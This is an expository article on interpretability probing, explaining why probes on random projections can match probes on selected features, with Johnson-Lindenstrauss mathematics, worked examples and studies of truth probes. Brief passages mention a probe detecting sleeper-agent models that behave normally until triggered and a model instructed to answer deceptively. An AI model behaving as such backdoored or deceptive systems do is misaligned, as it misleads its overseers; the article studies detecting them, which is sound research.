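# Johnson-Lindenstrauss artefacts in probing: why random features can match learned classifiers

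## What a probe on a few features is taken to show

Probing tests what information a neural network carries internally. A researcher runs examples labelled for a concept through the network, records the numbers it computes partway through, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from those numbers. Often the classifier gets only a few features, say 50 out of tens of thousands. If it does well, the researcher concludes that the network represents the concept in those 50 features, but 50 features drawn at random sometimes do nearly as well.

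A random projection is a linear map with randomly drawn entries that turns a long list of numbers into a shorter one. A Johnson-Lindenstrauss artefact is accuracy that is mistaken for evidence about the chosen features, although almost any random projection of the same size would match it. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established term, and is named after the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about how well random projections keep the distances between points.

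### Activations, probes and scores

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation, a vector of *d* numbers, for each token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that is often used in this literature, *d* is 2,304, so the word "dreadful" in a film review has an activation of 2,304 numbers at layer 12.

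A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations to predict a label, without changing the network. For example, a probe can be trained on labelled reviews to predict whether a review is favourable. Training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. For an activation $a$, the probe computes the score $w \cdot a + b$ and predicts "favourable review" if the score is above zero.

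Since $w$ is a vector with *d* entries, it defines a direction in the space of activations. Projecting an activation onto a direction gives one number, which measures how far the activation lies along it. Several directions span a subspace, the set of all vectors that can be built by adding multiples of them. Two directions span a plane, for instance, and projecting onto that plane reduces an activation from 2,304 numbers to two. Much of the interest in directions comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store concepts as directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings and fails in others.

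A readout is the set of weights, fitted using labels, that turns features into an answer. An ordinary linear probe is a readout on all *d* numbers. A probe on 50 features is a readout with 50 weights and an offset, whether those features are learned or random.

Researchers usually score a readout by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples not used for fitting. A readout fitted on 800 reviews that classifies 170 of 200 others correctly has a held-out accuracy of 85%. This number means little without the base rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020) describes a probe for the grammar of Latin words that averaged slightly over 65%, where the base rate was also 65%.

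The other common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose two favourable reviews score 3 and 5, and two unfavourable ones score 1 and 4. The favourable review scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC doesn't require a threshold, which makes it useful for testing a single direction.

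### Where the few features come from

The simplest features to choose from are single neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited probes to at most *k* neurons, a method they called sparse probing, and tested them on more than 100 concepts in seven language models. They hoped that a probe with so little room to memorise would give more reliable evidence that the model represents a concept and uses it, but warned that firm conclusions need careful follow-up.

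Neurons make awkward units, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt at better ones. It is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Its units are latents, and each latent has an encoder vector that decides when it fires and a decoder vector that it adds to the sum. In the basic design, the latents take the values

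$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E a + b_E),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the rebuilt activation is $\hat a = W_D h + b_D$. Training minimises $\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$. The first term rewards a faithful copy and the second pushes most latents to zero.

SAE dictionaries are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents, or 32 for every dimension of the activation. They aimed to have between 80 and 320 latents fire at a time. In good cases, a person can name what a latent means. Early work on small models found latents for legal terminology and DNA sequences.

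SAEs are trained without concept labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards which latents go with which concept. The standard procedure is again sparse probing, as set out by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. For each concept, they compare every latent's average value on positive and negative examples, keep the *k* latents with the largest difference, and train a readout on those alone. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran this test on a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B and got an average accuracy of 72% with one latent and 85% with five.

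### Four claims in one score

A method picks *k* features from a large pool, and a readout on those *k* classifies held-out examples well. The usual inference is that the *k* features represent the concept.

Karvonen and colleagues state that if latents line up with a concept, a probe on them will have high accuracy. People want to infer the converse, that high accuracy means the latents line up with the concept. That inference works only if latents that don't line up would have scored badly, which has to be tested by probing some of them.

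The word "represent" also packs together at least four claims:

1. Presence: the information is in the activations.
2. Concentration: it is concentrated in these *k* features, more than in others that one might have taken.
3. Origin: training put it there.
4. Use: the network relies on it when it produces its output.

Accuracy alone supports presence and nothing further down the list.

Even a claim that a feature is present needs some care, because a probe detects whatever separates the two sets of examples. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the other set consists of random words, the probe may only have found a feature for people in general, and if both sets are names, it may have found a feature for anything political. A probe can also score well by memorising individual words, which researchers check for using control tasks with made-up labels.

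For some purposes, such as detecting dangerous behaviour, a probe only needs to show that information is present in the network, whether or not the network uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%.

A probe's score on a few features cannot by itself show that information is concentrated in them, because that claim requires a comparison with other features. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. To test a claim about particular features, we need to compare their score with the scores of other sets of the same size. Johnson-Lindenstrauss artefacts affect this comparison because a random set can score just as well.

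A network can carry information about its input without having learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people. The paper describes a similar result with an untrained version of BERT, an older language model, whose weights were set at random. A simple probe on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted their sentiment with some success. The paper classes this partly as a mismatch between measurement and claim, because the probe measures whether a concept can be decoded from the network, while people report that the network computes it.

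Safety researchers often care most about whether a model uses a property, and this is probably the hardest claim to establish with a probe, because networks also encode properties they don't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports experiments on synthetic data in which models encoded linguistic properties incidentally, so a probe could find them whether or not they mattered to the task.

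To test whether a network uses what a probe detects, one has to change the activations and watch what the network does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this with an existing probe that tells true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked 16,384 SAE latents in two ways: by how closely each latent's decoder vector lines up with the probe's weights, and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to that latent. The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 latents and 22 of their top 200. Removing latents that ranked high in both flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements. Removing the same number that ranked high only in the probe's ranking flipped about 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%. For this one probe and model, the probe's weights are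 therefore a poor guide to what the model uses, though still some guide, since 6% is well above 1%.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) used a cleaner setting in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained tiny models to complete strings of nested brackets, where the correct nesting depth at every position is known. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of depth correlated with the truth at about 0.67, yet removing the directions the probe found did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket back to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. Even here, "decodable but unused" may be too strong, because further interventions suggested that the model uses the same geometry to set up that link.

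### Fifty chosen features and fifty random ones

In a hypothetical case, a method selects 50 features for a concept, and a readout trained on them scores 90% on held-out examples, half of them positive. A readout trained in the same way on projections of the same activations onto 50 random directions scores 88%.

Guessing gives 50%, so the random features account for 38 of the 40 points above chance, and careful selection adds the other two. With 1,000 test examples, two points is about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the scores as independent, so the gap could be noise. The invented numbers are realistic. When Korznikov and colleagues held parts of their SAEs at or near random values, the sparse probing score was 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

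The 88% result from random directions doesn't weaken the claim that the information is present in the activations. If anything it strengthens that claim, since the information must be spread widely enough for an arbitrary set of directions to pick it up. The result also doesn't change the evidence about where the information comes from or whether the model uses it. It does undermine the claim that the information is concentrated in the 50 chosen features, because most of their 90% score reflects the activations as a whole.

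It is easy to misread "random features" here. Only the choice of features is random. The readout on top of them has seen the labels, exactly as the readout on the chosen features has. Stack the 50 random directions as the rows of a matrix $R$. The features of an activation $a$ are then $Ra$, and a readout with weights $v$ gives it, apart from the offset, the score

$$v \cdot (Ra) = (R^{\top} v) \cdot a.$$

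The right-hand side is a linear probe on the full activation. Its only constraint is that its weight vector $R^{\top} v$ must lie in the 50-dimensional subspace spanned by the random directions. Within that subspace, training can find the direction that best separates the labels. A single random direction with no fitted weights is a far weaker classifier, so a near-tie with 50 random features is little evidence of how well one of them would do alone.

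Random features have no handicap when there are enough of them. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows this for systems that convert a network's activations into scores for named concepts and then classify from those scores. If the activations occupy only an *m*-dimensional subspace and there are at least *m* concept scores, then even scores from completely random concept vectors determine the activation exactly, with probability 1, provided that any function applied to the scores is reversible. A sufficiently flexible classifier can then use the scores without losing any information. Fifty features cannot exactly determine activations that fill hundreds of dimensions, so the 88% needs a different explanation, in which an approximate copy of the geometry is good enough.

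Three controls help to separate the claims. The random-direction control replaces a learned direction with a random vector drawn without using the labels, and tests whether the choice of direction mattered. The shuffled-label control repeats the whole analysis with randomly permuted labels, and shows what score the procedure reaches when there is no real relation to find. The untrained-network control runs the analysis on the same architecture with random weights, and shows what score is possible without training.

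## How random projection keeps classes apart

A random projection from *d* dimensions to *k* can keep classes apart even though it depends on neither the data nor the labels. In 1984, William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved a lemma that helps explain why. For any finite set of points, some projection of this kind nearly preserves all the distances between them, and the *k* it needs does not depend on *d*.

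### The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma

Dasgupta and Gupta (2003), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, gave a version with an explicit constant. Take *n* points in *d* dimensions and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If

$$k \ge \frac{4 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3},$$

then there is a map $f$ into *k* dimensions such that every pair of points $u$ and $v$ satisfies

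$$(1-\varepsilon)\|u-v\|^2 \le \|f(u)-f(v)\|^2 \le (1+\varepsilon)\|u-v\|^2.$$

For 1,000 points and a distortion of 20%, the numerator is 27.6 and the denominator is 0.0173, so *k* must be about 1,594. This holds whether the points start in 5,000 dimensions or 5 million. Since the tolerance applies to squared distances, the distances themselves stay between 0.89 and 1.10 times their original values. The required *k* is proportional to the logarithm of the number of points, so a million points need about 3,188 dimensions, twice as many as 1,000 points need.

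The proof starts with one vector of length 1 and a random *k*-dimensional subspace. The vector's projection onto that subspace has an average squared length of *k*/*d*, because the subspace covers *k* of the *d* dimensions and favours no direction. Multiplying the projection by $\sqrt{d/k}$ restores the original squared length on average. Dasgupta and Gupta then show that large deviations from this average are rare. With *k* as above, the chance that a given pair of points is distorted by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2/n^2$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the chance that at least one is distorted by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $1 - 1/n$.

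Each draw therefore succeeds with probability at least $1/n$, which is enough to prove that a good map exists. This bound is loose, guaranteeing only a 0.1% chance for 1,000 points. If the matrix has independent Gaussian entries, a direct calculation puts the chance of preserving all 499,500 pairwise distances within the allowed error above 97%.

Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, proved that for some sets of points no map, even a nonlinear one, can preserve distances as accurately while reducing the lemma's number of dimensions by more than a constant factor. They also point out that *n* points span at most *n* dimensions, so projecting onto their span keeps every distance exactly. For 1,000 points this takes at most 1,000 dimensions, fewer than the lemma's 1,594, but finding the span requires looking at the data.

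Probes often use far fewer features than either number. In the hypothetical case above, 50 random directions reached 88%. For 1,000 points, the lemma's formula has no solution below 166 dimensions at any level of distortion, so it cannot explain that score.

A calculation in the tutorial *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma, Linear and Nonlinear Random Projections, Random Fourier Features* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2021) can be used to estimate the distortion at *k* = 50. With suitably scaled Gaussian entries, the ratio of the new squared distance to the old one follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* degrees of freedom, divided by *k*. This ratio has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/k}$, which is 0.2 for 50 directions, so roughly three pairs in ten are off by more than 20%. Most distances are therefore roughly preserved, and most of the lemma's 1,594 dimensions are needed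 only to limit the error for the worst of half a million pairs.

### Why a classifier needs less

A classifier doesn't need projection to preserve every distance. Two favourable reviews can land on the same spot without harming a sentiment probe, as long as no unfavourable review lands there too. Bandeira, Mixon and Recht (2014) build on this observation in *Compressive classification and the rare eclipse problem*. They enclose each class in a convex body and ask how small *k* can be before the two projected bodies overlap (the "eclipse" of the title).

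For two balls with radii $r_1$ and $r_2$ whose centres are a distance $D$ apart, a random projection usually keeps them separate if

$$k \ge d\left(\frac{r_1+r_2}{D}\right)^2 + O(\sqrt{d}),$$

where the last term is a correction that grows no faster than $\sqrt{d}$. If the radii are 1 and the centres are 10 apart, the main term is 4% of *d*, or 92 dimensions for Gemma-2-2B. The balls may contain any number of points. Doubling the distance between the centres cuts the main term to a quarter.

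Requiring entire balls to stay apart is still strict, since a probe can be useful while getting some points wrong. *Sharp Generalization Error Bounds for Randomly-projected Classifiers* (Durrant and Kabán, 2013) instead calculates the flipping probability, which is the chance that projection changes the classifier's answer for a single point.

Let $h$ be the weight vector of a linear classifier trained on full activations, and let $\theta$ be the angle between $h$ and an activation $a$ that the classifier places on the positive side. (Appending a constant 1 to every activation lets us treat any offset as one more weight.) After projection by a matrix $R$ with independent Gaussian entries, the score $h \cdot a$ becomes $(Rh)\cdot(Ra)$. The predicted class flips if this new score is negative.

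Scaling $h$ and $a$ to length 1 changes no signs. Each row of $R$ then contributes a product $uv$ to the new score, where $u$ is the row's projection of $h$ and $v$ is its projection of $a$. These are two Gaussian numbers with equal variance and correlation $\cos\theta$. Since

$$uv = \tfrac14\left[(u+v)^2 - (u-v)^2\right],$$

each row adds a positive square and subtracts another, independent one. On average the positive square is larger by a factor of $(1+\cos\theta)/(1-\cos\theta)$, which is 1.86 for $\cos\theta = 0.3$. With one row, chance can easily reverse the order. With 50 rows, the sums of squares settle near their averages and a reversal is rare. The original dimension *d* appears nowhere in the calculation.

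Durrant and Kabán's exact result is

$$f_k(\theta) = \frac{\int_0^\theta \sin^{k-1}\phi \, d\phi}{\int_0^\pi \sin^{k-1}\phi \, d\phi}.$$

For one random direction this reduces to $\theta/\pi$, so a point at 60 degrees to the classifier flips a third of the time. In Kabán and Durrant (2017), *Structure-aware error bounds for linear classification with the zero-one loss*, there is a simpler upper bound, $\exp(-k\cos^2\theta/2)$. For a point with $\cos\theta = 0.3$, the two compare as follows:

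| Random directions *k* | Exact flipping probability | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.015 | 0.105 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

At *k* = 50, the upper bound on the flip rate is about one in ten, while the true rate is about one in 65. The lemma gives no guarantee at this size and is a poor guide to how well a classifier can perform.

If a full probe gets 5% of its training examples wrong and the flipping probability averages 1.5% over the training set, the projected classifier gets at most 6.5% wrong, averaged over draws of $R$. A readout that minimises training errors on the random features does at least as well, because $Rh$ is one of the weight vectors it could choose. Fitting the weights adds some error on held-out examples, but this added error falls as *k* falls, because a readout with fewer weights can fit fewer arbitrary labellings. A probe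 on random features may therefore generalise better than the full one when labels are scarce.

Averaging over points also avoids a problem with earlier bounds that relied on the lemma. Durrant and Kabán note that those bounds became looser with more training data, "contrary to expectation and experience", because each added point meant more distances to preserve.

The number of directions needed depends on the angle $\theta$. A point on the boundary, with $\cos\theta = 0$, flips half the time for any $k < d$. Reducing the upper bound to 1% requires $k = 2\ln(100)/\cos^2\theta$. That is about 102 directions at $\cos\theta = 0.3$, but more than 10,000 at $\cos\theta = 0.03$, well above the 2,304 dimensions of a Gemma-2-2B activation. The average flipping probability is low when most points lie at a large enough angle from the boundary, even if a few lie close to it.

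### What the lemma does not preserve

A probe has to find a difference between classes amid variation within each class. Preserving distances between points, as described by the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, does not guarantee that the ratio of that difference to the variation is preserved.

Suppose two equally common classes have activations in *d* = 4,096 dimensions. Within each class, activations follow a Gaussian around the class mean with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the two means are $\Delta = 20$ apart. A full probe separates these classes almost perfectly. Yet the average squared distance between two activations is 8,192 within a class and 8,592 between classes, only 5% more. A map that distorts squared distances by up to 20% could erase that difference and still satisfy the lemma.

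Projecting onto *k* random perpendicular unit vectors leaves the noise along each one with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the means has length $\Delta$, and the projection keeps on average a fraction *k*/*d* of its squared length, so the projected means are about $\Delta\sqrt{k/d}$ apart.

*Signal Processing With Compressive Measurements* (Davenport, Boufounos and colleagues, 2010) likewise describes distances between signals shrinking by a factor of about $\sqrt{k/d}$ while the noise variance stays the same. Multiplying all the features by $\sqrt{d/k}$, as in the lemma's proof, restores the distance between the means to $\Delta$ but magnifies the noise by the same factor, so it doesn't help any readout separate the classes.

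For two equally common Gaussian classes with unit noise and means a distance $s$ apart, the best possible rule puts the threshold halfway between them. A point is misclassified when its noise exceeds $s/2$ in the wrong direction. The best accuracy is therefore $\Phi(s/2)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Substituting the shrunken distance gives

$$\text{best accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2}\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}\right).$$

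Niyazi, Kammoun and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic Analysis of an Ensemble of Randomly Projected Linear Discriminants*, give the same rule for linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that is optimal for Gaussian classes with equal covariance. In the example it produces these values:

| Random directions *k* | Share of the *d* dimensions | Distance between means | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
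| 1 | 0.02% | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.4% | 1.25 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 1.6% | 2.5 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 6.3% | 5 | 0.994 |

(For *k* = 1 the rule itself gives 0.56. Single directions vary so much that the average over draws is slightly lower, at 0.55.)

The flipping probability also gives an estimate of the error. A typical activation in this example lies 10 units from the boundary and has noise of length 64, so its $\cos\theta$ is about 0.15. At *k* = 256, its flipping probability is 0.0065, close to the 0.6% error in the table. The ball argument does not apply here because balls of radius 64 with centres 20 apart overlap even before projection.

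The learned alternative is to project onto the line joining the two class means, which keeps all 20 units of separation and gives nearly 100% accuracy, against 55% for one random direction. Using 256 random directions is almost as accurate as using the learned one, even though it loses three quarters of the separation, because the classes were much further apart than the probe needed. Random features can match learned ones only when there is such a surplus. If the means were 4 units apart instead of 20, a full probe would still reach 97.7%, but one on 256 random directions would reach only 69%.

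As *k* grows, accuracy depends less on which random matrix is drawn. At *k* = 16, draws within one standard deviation of the average give accuracies from about 70% to 77%, and at *k* = 64 the range is 87% to 91%. Davenport and colleagues compared 100 random matrices on a detection problem and found that none performed very differently from the prediction, and that the spread narrowed as problems grew larger.

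Projecting onto very few random directions typically loses structure. In *Random-projection ensemble classification*, Cannings and Samworth (2015) projected 200 observations from 50 dimensions onto random planes. They observe that many of these projections destroy the class structure, and in their plots it reappears only when they keep the best plane out of 100. Under the rule above, a random plane in 50 dimensions would keep a fifth of the separation.

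### When the variance is uneven

The rule $\sqrt{k/d}$ assumes equal noise in every direction. Under that assumption, the hypothetical probe from earlier could score 88% on 50 random directions in 2,304 dimensions only if the class means were about 16 standard deviations apart. A full probe would then make almost no errors. If random features score 88% and the full probe scores only slightly more, the variation must be concentrated in fewer than *d* dimensions.

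In the extreme case, all activations lie in a subspace of *r* dimensions. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span it, so that each activation is $a = Uz$ for some list $z$ of *r* numbers. The random features are then

$$Ra = (RU)z.$$

If *k* is at least *r*, the columns of $RU$ are linearly independent with probability 1, so the features determine $z$ exactly. Any linear readout of the full activation can therefore be reproduced exactly by a linear readout of the random features. This is a linear counterpart of the result for random concept scores mentioned earlier.

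When *k* only just equals *r*, projection may shrink some directions within the subspace so severely that a readout can recover them only with very large weights, which most training methods penalise. Making *k* modestly larger than *r* removes the problem. Davenport and colleagues state that, for a fixed tolerance, a number of random measurements proportional to *r* nearly preserves the length of every vector in the subspace at once.

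Real activations rarely fit exactly into a small subspace, but their variance may be concentrated. The effective rank is roughly the number of dimensions over which the variance is spread. One common measure is

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up its diagonal entries. If *r* directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the result is *r*. If one direction dominates all others, it is close to 1.

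### A single random direction

With *k* = 1 there is a simple formula for uneven noise. Let $\delta$ be the vector from one class mean to the other, and let $\Sigma$ now be the covariance within each class. Draw a direction with independent standard normal entries. The projected means differ by $g\|\delta\|$, where $g$ is a standard normal number. The variance of the projected noise is close to $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, provided that its effective rank is fairly large. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, the separation is therefore about

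$$s \approx \frac{|g|\,\|\delta\|}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}}.$$

A random direction picks up noise from all dimensions of the activations, so how well it separates the classes depends on the size of the difference between their means relative to the total variance. A learned direction can avoid most of that noise.

The AUROC of a single direction is $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$ if we use the labels to choose its sign. Without that choice, half of all random directions rank the examples backwards, and the average AUROC is exactly 0.5.

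Suppose the best direction separates the classes by 10 standard deviations. If the noise is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has an average AUROC of about 0.54, and one direction in 22 exceeds 0.59. If the same noise is confined to 100 dimensions that also contain $\delta$, the average rises to 0.70, and one direction in 22 exceeds 0.92. Anyone who tries many random directions and keeps the best will find these high scores by chance.

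A single random direction can also do well when $\|\delta\|$ is large compared with $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$. That can happen if the two sets of examples differ in something obvious, such as format, besides the concept the probe is supposed to detect. If $\|\delta\|$ is twice $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$, the average AUROC is about 0.80, which suggests that the examples are easy to tell apart in many ways.

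### When random features should match learned ones

For several random directions, the location of the concept matters as well as the number of dimensions. An equation in the analysis by Niyazi and colleagues leads to a general rule for Gaussian classes when *k* and *d* are both large. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the noise along its *i*-th principal direction, and find the number $\tau$ for which

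$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\tau} = k.$$

The fraction $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\tau)$ is then the share of the squared separation along direction *i* that survives the projection. The shares add up to *k*, the number of dimensions after projection, and directions with more variance have larger shares. If all variances are equal, each share is *k*/*d*, as in the earlier rule.

Consider 4,096 dimensions in which 64 directions have a variance of 100 and the others a variance of 1. The effective rank is about 169. One concept separates the classes along a high-variance direction and another along a low-variance direction. Each difference is 4 standard deviations of the noise along its own direction, so a full probe reads both concepts with an accuracy of 97.7%. Random features treat them very differently:

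| Features given to the readout | Concept in a high-variance direction | Concept in a low-variance direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 random direction (average) | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 50 random directions | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 256 random directions | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| The best single direction | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A set of 256 random directions preserves about 84% of the squared separation for the first concept and 5% for the second. For the first concept, 256 learned features could beat the random set by only about one percentage point. If someone read a 97% score on the learned features as evidence about those features in particular, the result would be a Johnson-Lindenstrauss artefact. For the second concept, the same score would be 30 percentage points above the random set's, which would be good evidence that the learned features capture something most sets of that size miss.

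These predictions concern random directions, which mix all the coordinates of an activation, not randomly chosen neurons or latents. Lim and Durrant (2017), in *Linear Dimensionality Reduction in Linear Time*, show that keeping *k* random coordinates preserves distances only if the data are spread fairly evenly over the coordinates. Their guarantee requires that no squared coordinate exceed $c/d$ of a vector's squared length, for some constant $c$, and the *k* it needs grows with $c^2$. The constant was between 2.2 and 9.7 in 23 natural images, but between 56 and 71 in a sparse drug-discovery dataset. In the worst case, a vector has a single non-zero entry and is lost entirely unless that coordinate is selected. The latents of a sparse autoencoder are sparse by design, so a probe on 50 random latents may score far below one on 50 random directions in the original activation space.

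Random directions should perform nearly as well as learned features when the readout uses at least as many of them as the effective rank and the concept lies among the high-variance directions. They should also do so when the classes are so far apart that losing most of the separation does little harm. They should perform much worse when the readout uses only one or a few of them and the variance is spread widely, or when the concept lies in a low-variance direction, even if a full probe reads it almost perfectly. Two probes with the same accuracy on full activations can therefore have very different random floors (the scores that random features reach with the same selection and readout).

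## One random direction: probes for truth and for evaluation awareness

A single random direction should separate two classes poorly unless the gap between their means is large compared with the total variation. Two studies used random directions as a baseline for a learned one, and their results seem to conflict. In the 2023 study, random directions separated true answers from false ones with an average accuracy of 75% on some datasets. In the 2026 study, random directions separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an average AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance level. The studies scored their directions differently and applied them to different kinds of activations.

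### Finding a truth direction without labels

An ordinary probe for truth learns from statements that people have labelled true or false, which doesn't help with questions that people can't answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which needs no labels. It turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer. For "Are cats mammals?", the text $x^+$ ends in "Yes" and $x^-$ ends in "No". One of the two is true, but the method has no information about which.

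The most obvious difference within a pair is the final word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and does the same for "No". It then fits a linear probe that gives each text a probability $p$ of being true. The fitting minimises

$$\left[p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2,$$

averaged over all pairs. The first term, the consistency loss, is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. Giving every text a probability of 0.5 would satisfy it perfectly, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises that answer.

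To answer a question, CCS averages $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$ and predicts "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. That happens exactly when $p(x^+)$ is larger than $p(x^-)$, or equivalently when

$$w \cdot (a^+ - a^-) > 0,$$

where $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the centred activations. The offset cancels. A CCS probe is therefore one direction applied to the differences within pairs, with a threshold at zero.

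CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models. Reading the answer from the models' own outputs, adjusted for their bias towards particular answers, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues did not report how well a random direction would do.

### Untrained probes at 75%

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, provided that baseline for two of the models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J. UnifiedQA has 11 billion parameters and was further trained to answer questions, while GPT-J was trained only to predict the next token. Roger kept only the datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy.

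The baseline was an untrained CCS probe, a random Gaussian vector scaled to length 1. Over 10 seeds, these probes averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easy datasets. Trained CCS probes did better, but Roger argued that comparing them with a 50% guessing rate was misleading and that later work should use untrained probes as the baseline.

Nobody fits any weights here, so the labels enter the result only once, in the choice of sign.

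### What the sign swap adds

The CCS loss is the same for a probe that gets every answer right and one that gets every answer wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe's test-set answers both as given and flipped, and kept the higher accuracy, so a probe at 30% counts as 70%. (They describe a way to choose between the two without labels, at least in principle.) Roger used the same rule for the untrained probes.

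The rule matters for a random direction because a draw is as likely to produce $-w$ as $w$, and if one has an accuracy of 30%, the other has 70%. Without the swap, untrained probes would average 50% on every dataset, however well they separated the classes.

The swap also lifts useless probes above 50%. Suppose the predictions have nothing to do with the labels, and the test set has *n* questions. The accuracy then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$. Keeping the better of the two signs turns every shortfall into an excess, so the average becomes

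$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{2\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}.$$

With the swap, a useless probe averages 54% on 100 questions and 52% on 400, the size of most test sets in the original CCS experiments. It would reach 75% on 100 questions less than once in a million draws, so the untrained probes must have been picking up a real difference between the classes.

### How large the difference must be

In a comment on Roger's post, Collin Burns took the result as further evidence that directions with high accuracy can be salient, meaning prominent in the activations and easy to find. He objected to the claim that CCS beat random probes by only a modest margin, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate fivefold, from 25% to 5%. He also doubted that random directions would do as well on most models and datasets.

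The single-direction formula can test the first two points. Write $\rho$ for the ratio $\|\delta\|/\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$, the distance between the class means divided by the square root of the total variance within a class. Here the classes are pairs in which "Yes" is true and pairs in which "No" is true. If the labels choose the sign, the average accuracy of a random direction is

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\frac{\rho}{2},$$

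which equals 75% when $\rho = 2$. With equally common classes, the gap between the means adds $\|\delta\|^2/4$ to the total variance. At $\rho = 2$ this is exactly as much as all the variation within the classes, so half of the total variance lies along the line joining the two means.

That is an extremely prominent direction, so Burns was right about salience, at least for these datasets. UnifiedQA's activations have 1,024 dimensions. If the noise were spread evenly over them and the best direction had an accuracy of 95%, a random direction would average only 51.6%, leaving sampling noise aside.

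The fivefold reduction in error is also correct, but finding it took little searching. At $\rho = 2$, the formula predicts that the accuracies of random directions are spread uniformly between 50% and 100%, so about one draw in ten would reach 95%. Roger found that CCS scored higher than lucky random probes would explain, so reaching 95% reliably is still an achievement. The formula is only approximate here because it assumes Gaussian classes with noise in many dimensions, and real datasets contain questions that the model gets wrong.

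The salience also depends on how CCS prepares its data. The two texts in a pair share their topic, length and style, so subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what they have in common. This shrinks $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ but preserves the effect of the answer. A direction that dominates the differences within pairs may therefore account for very little of the variance in the original activations.

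### Twenty perpendicular probes

Roger also asked whether CCS finds a unique direction. He trained 20 probes in sequence, requiring each one's direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. With all datasets combined, average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 probes. In UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like directions, and that finding the one that matches the model's beliefs might be hard.

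Probes along perpendicular directions can still detect the same difference. In a simple example Roger gave in the comments, every positive data point is at (1, 1, ..., 1) and every negative one is at (−1, −1, ..., −1). Each coordinate classifies the data perfectly, and the coordinate axes are all perpendicular to one another, although the data vary along only one line.

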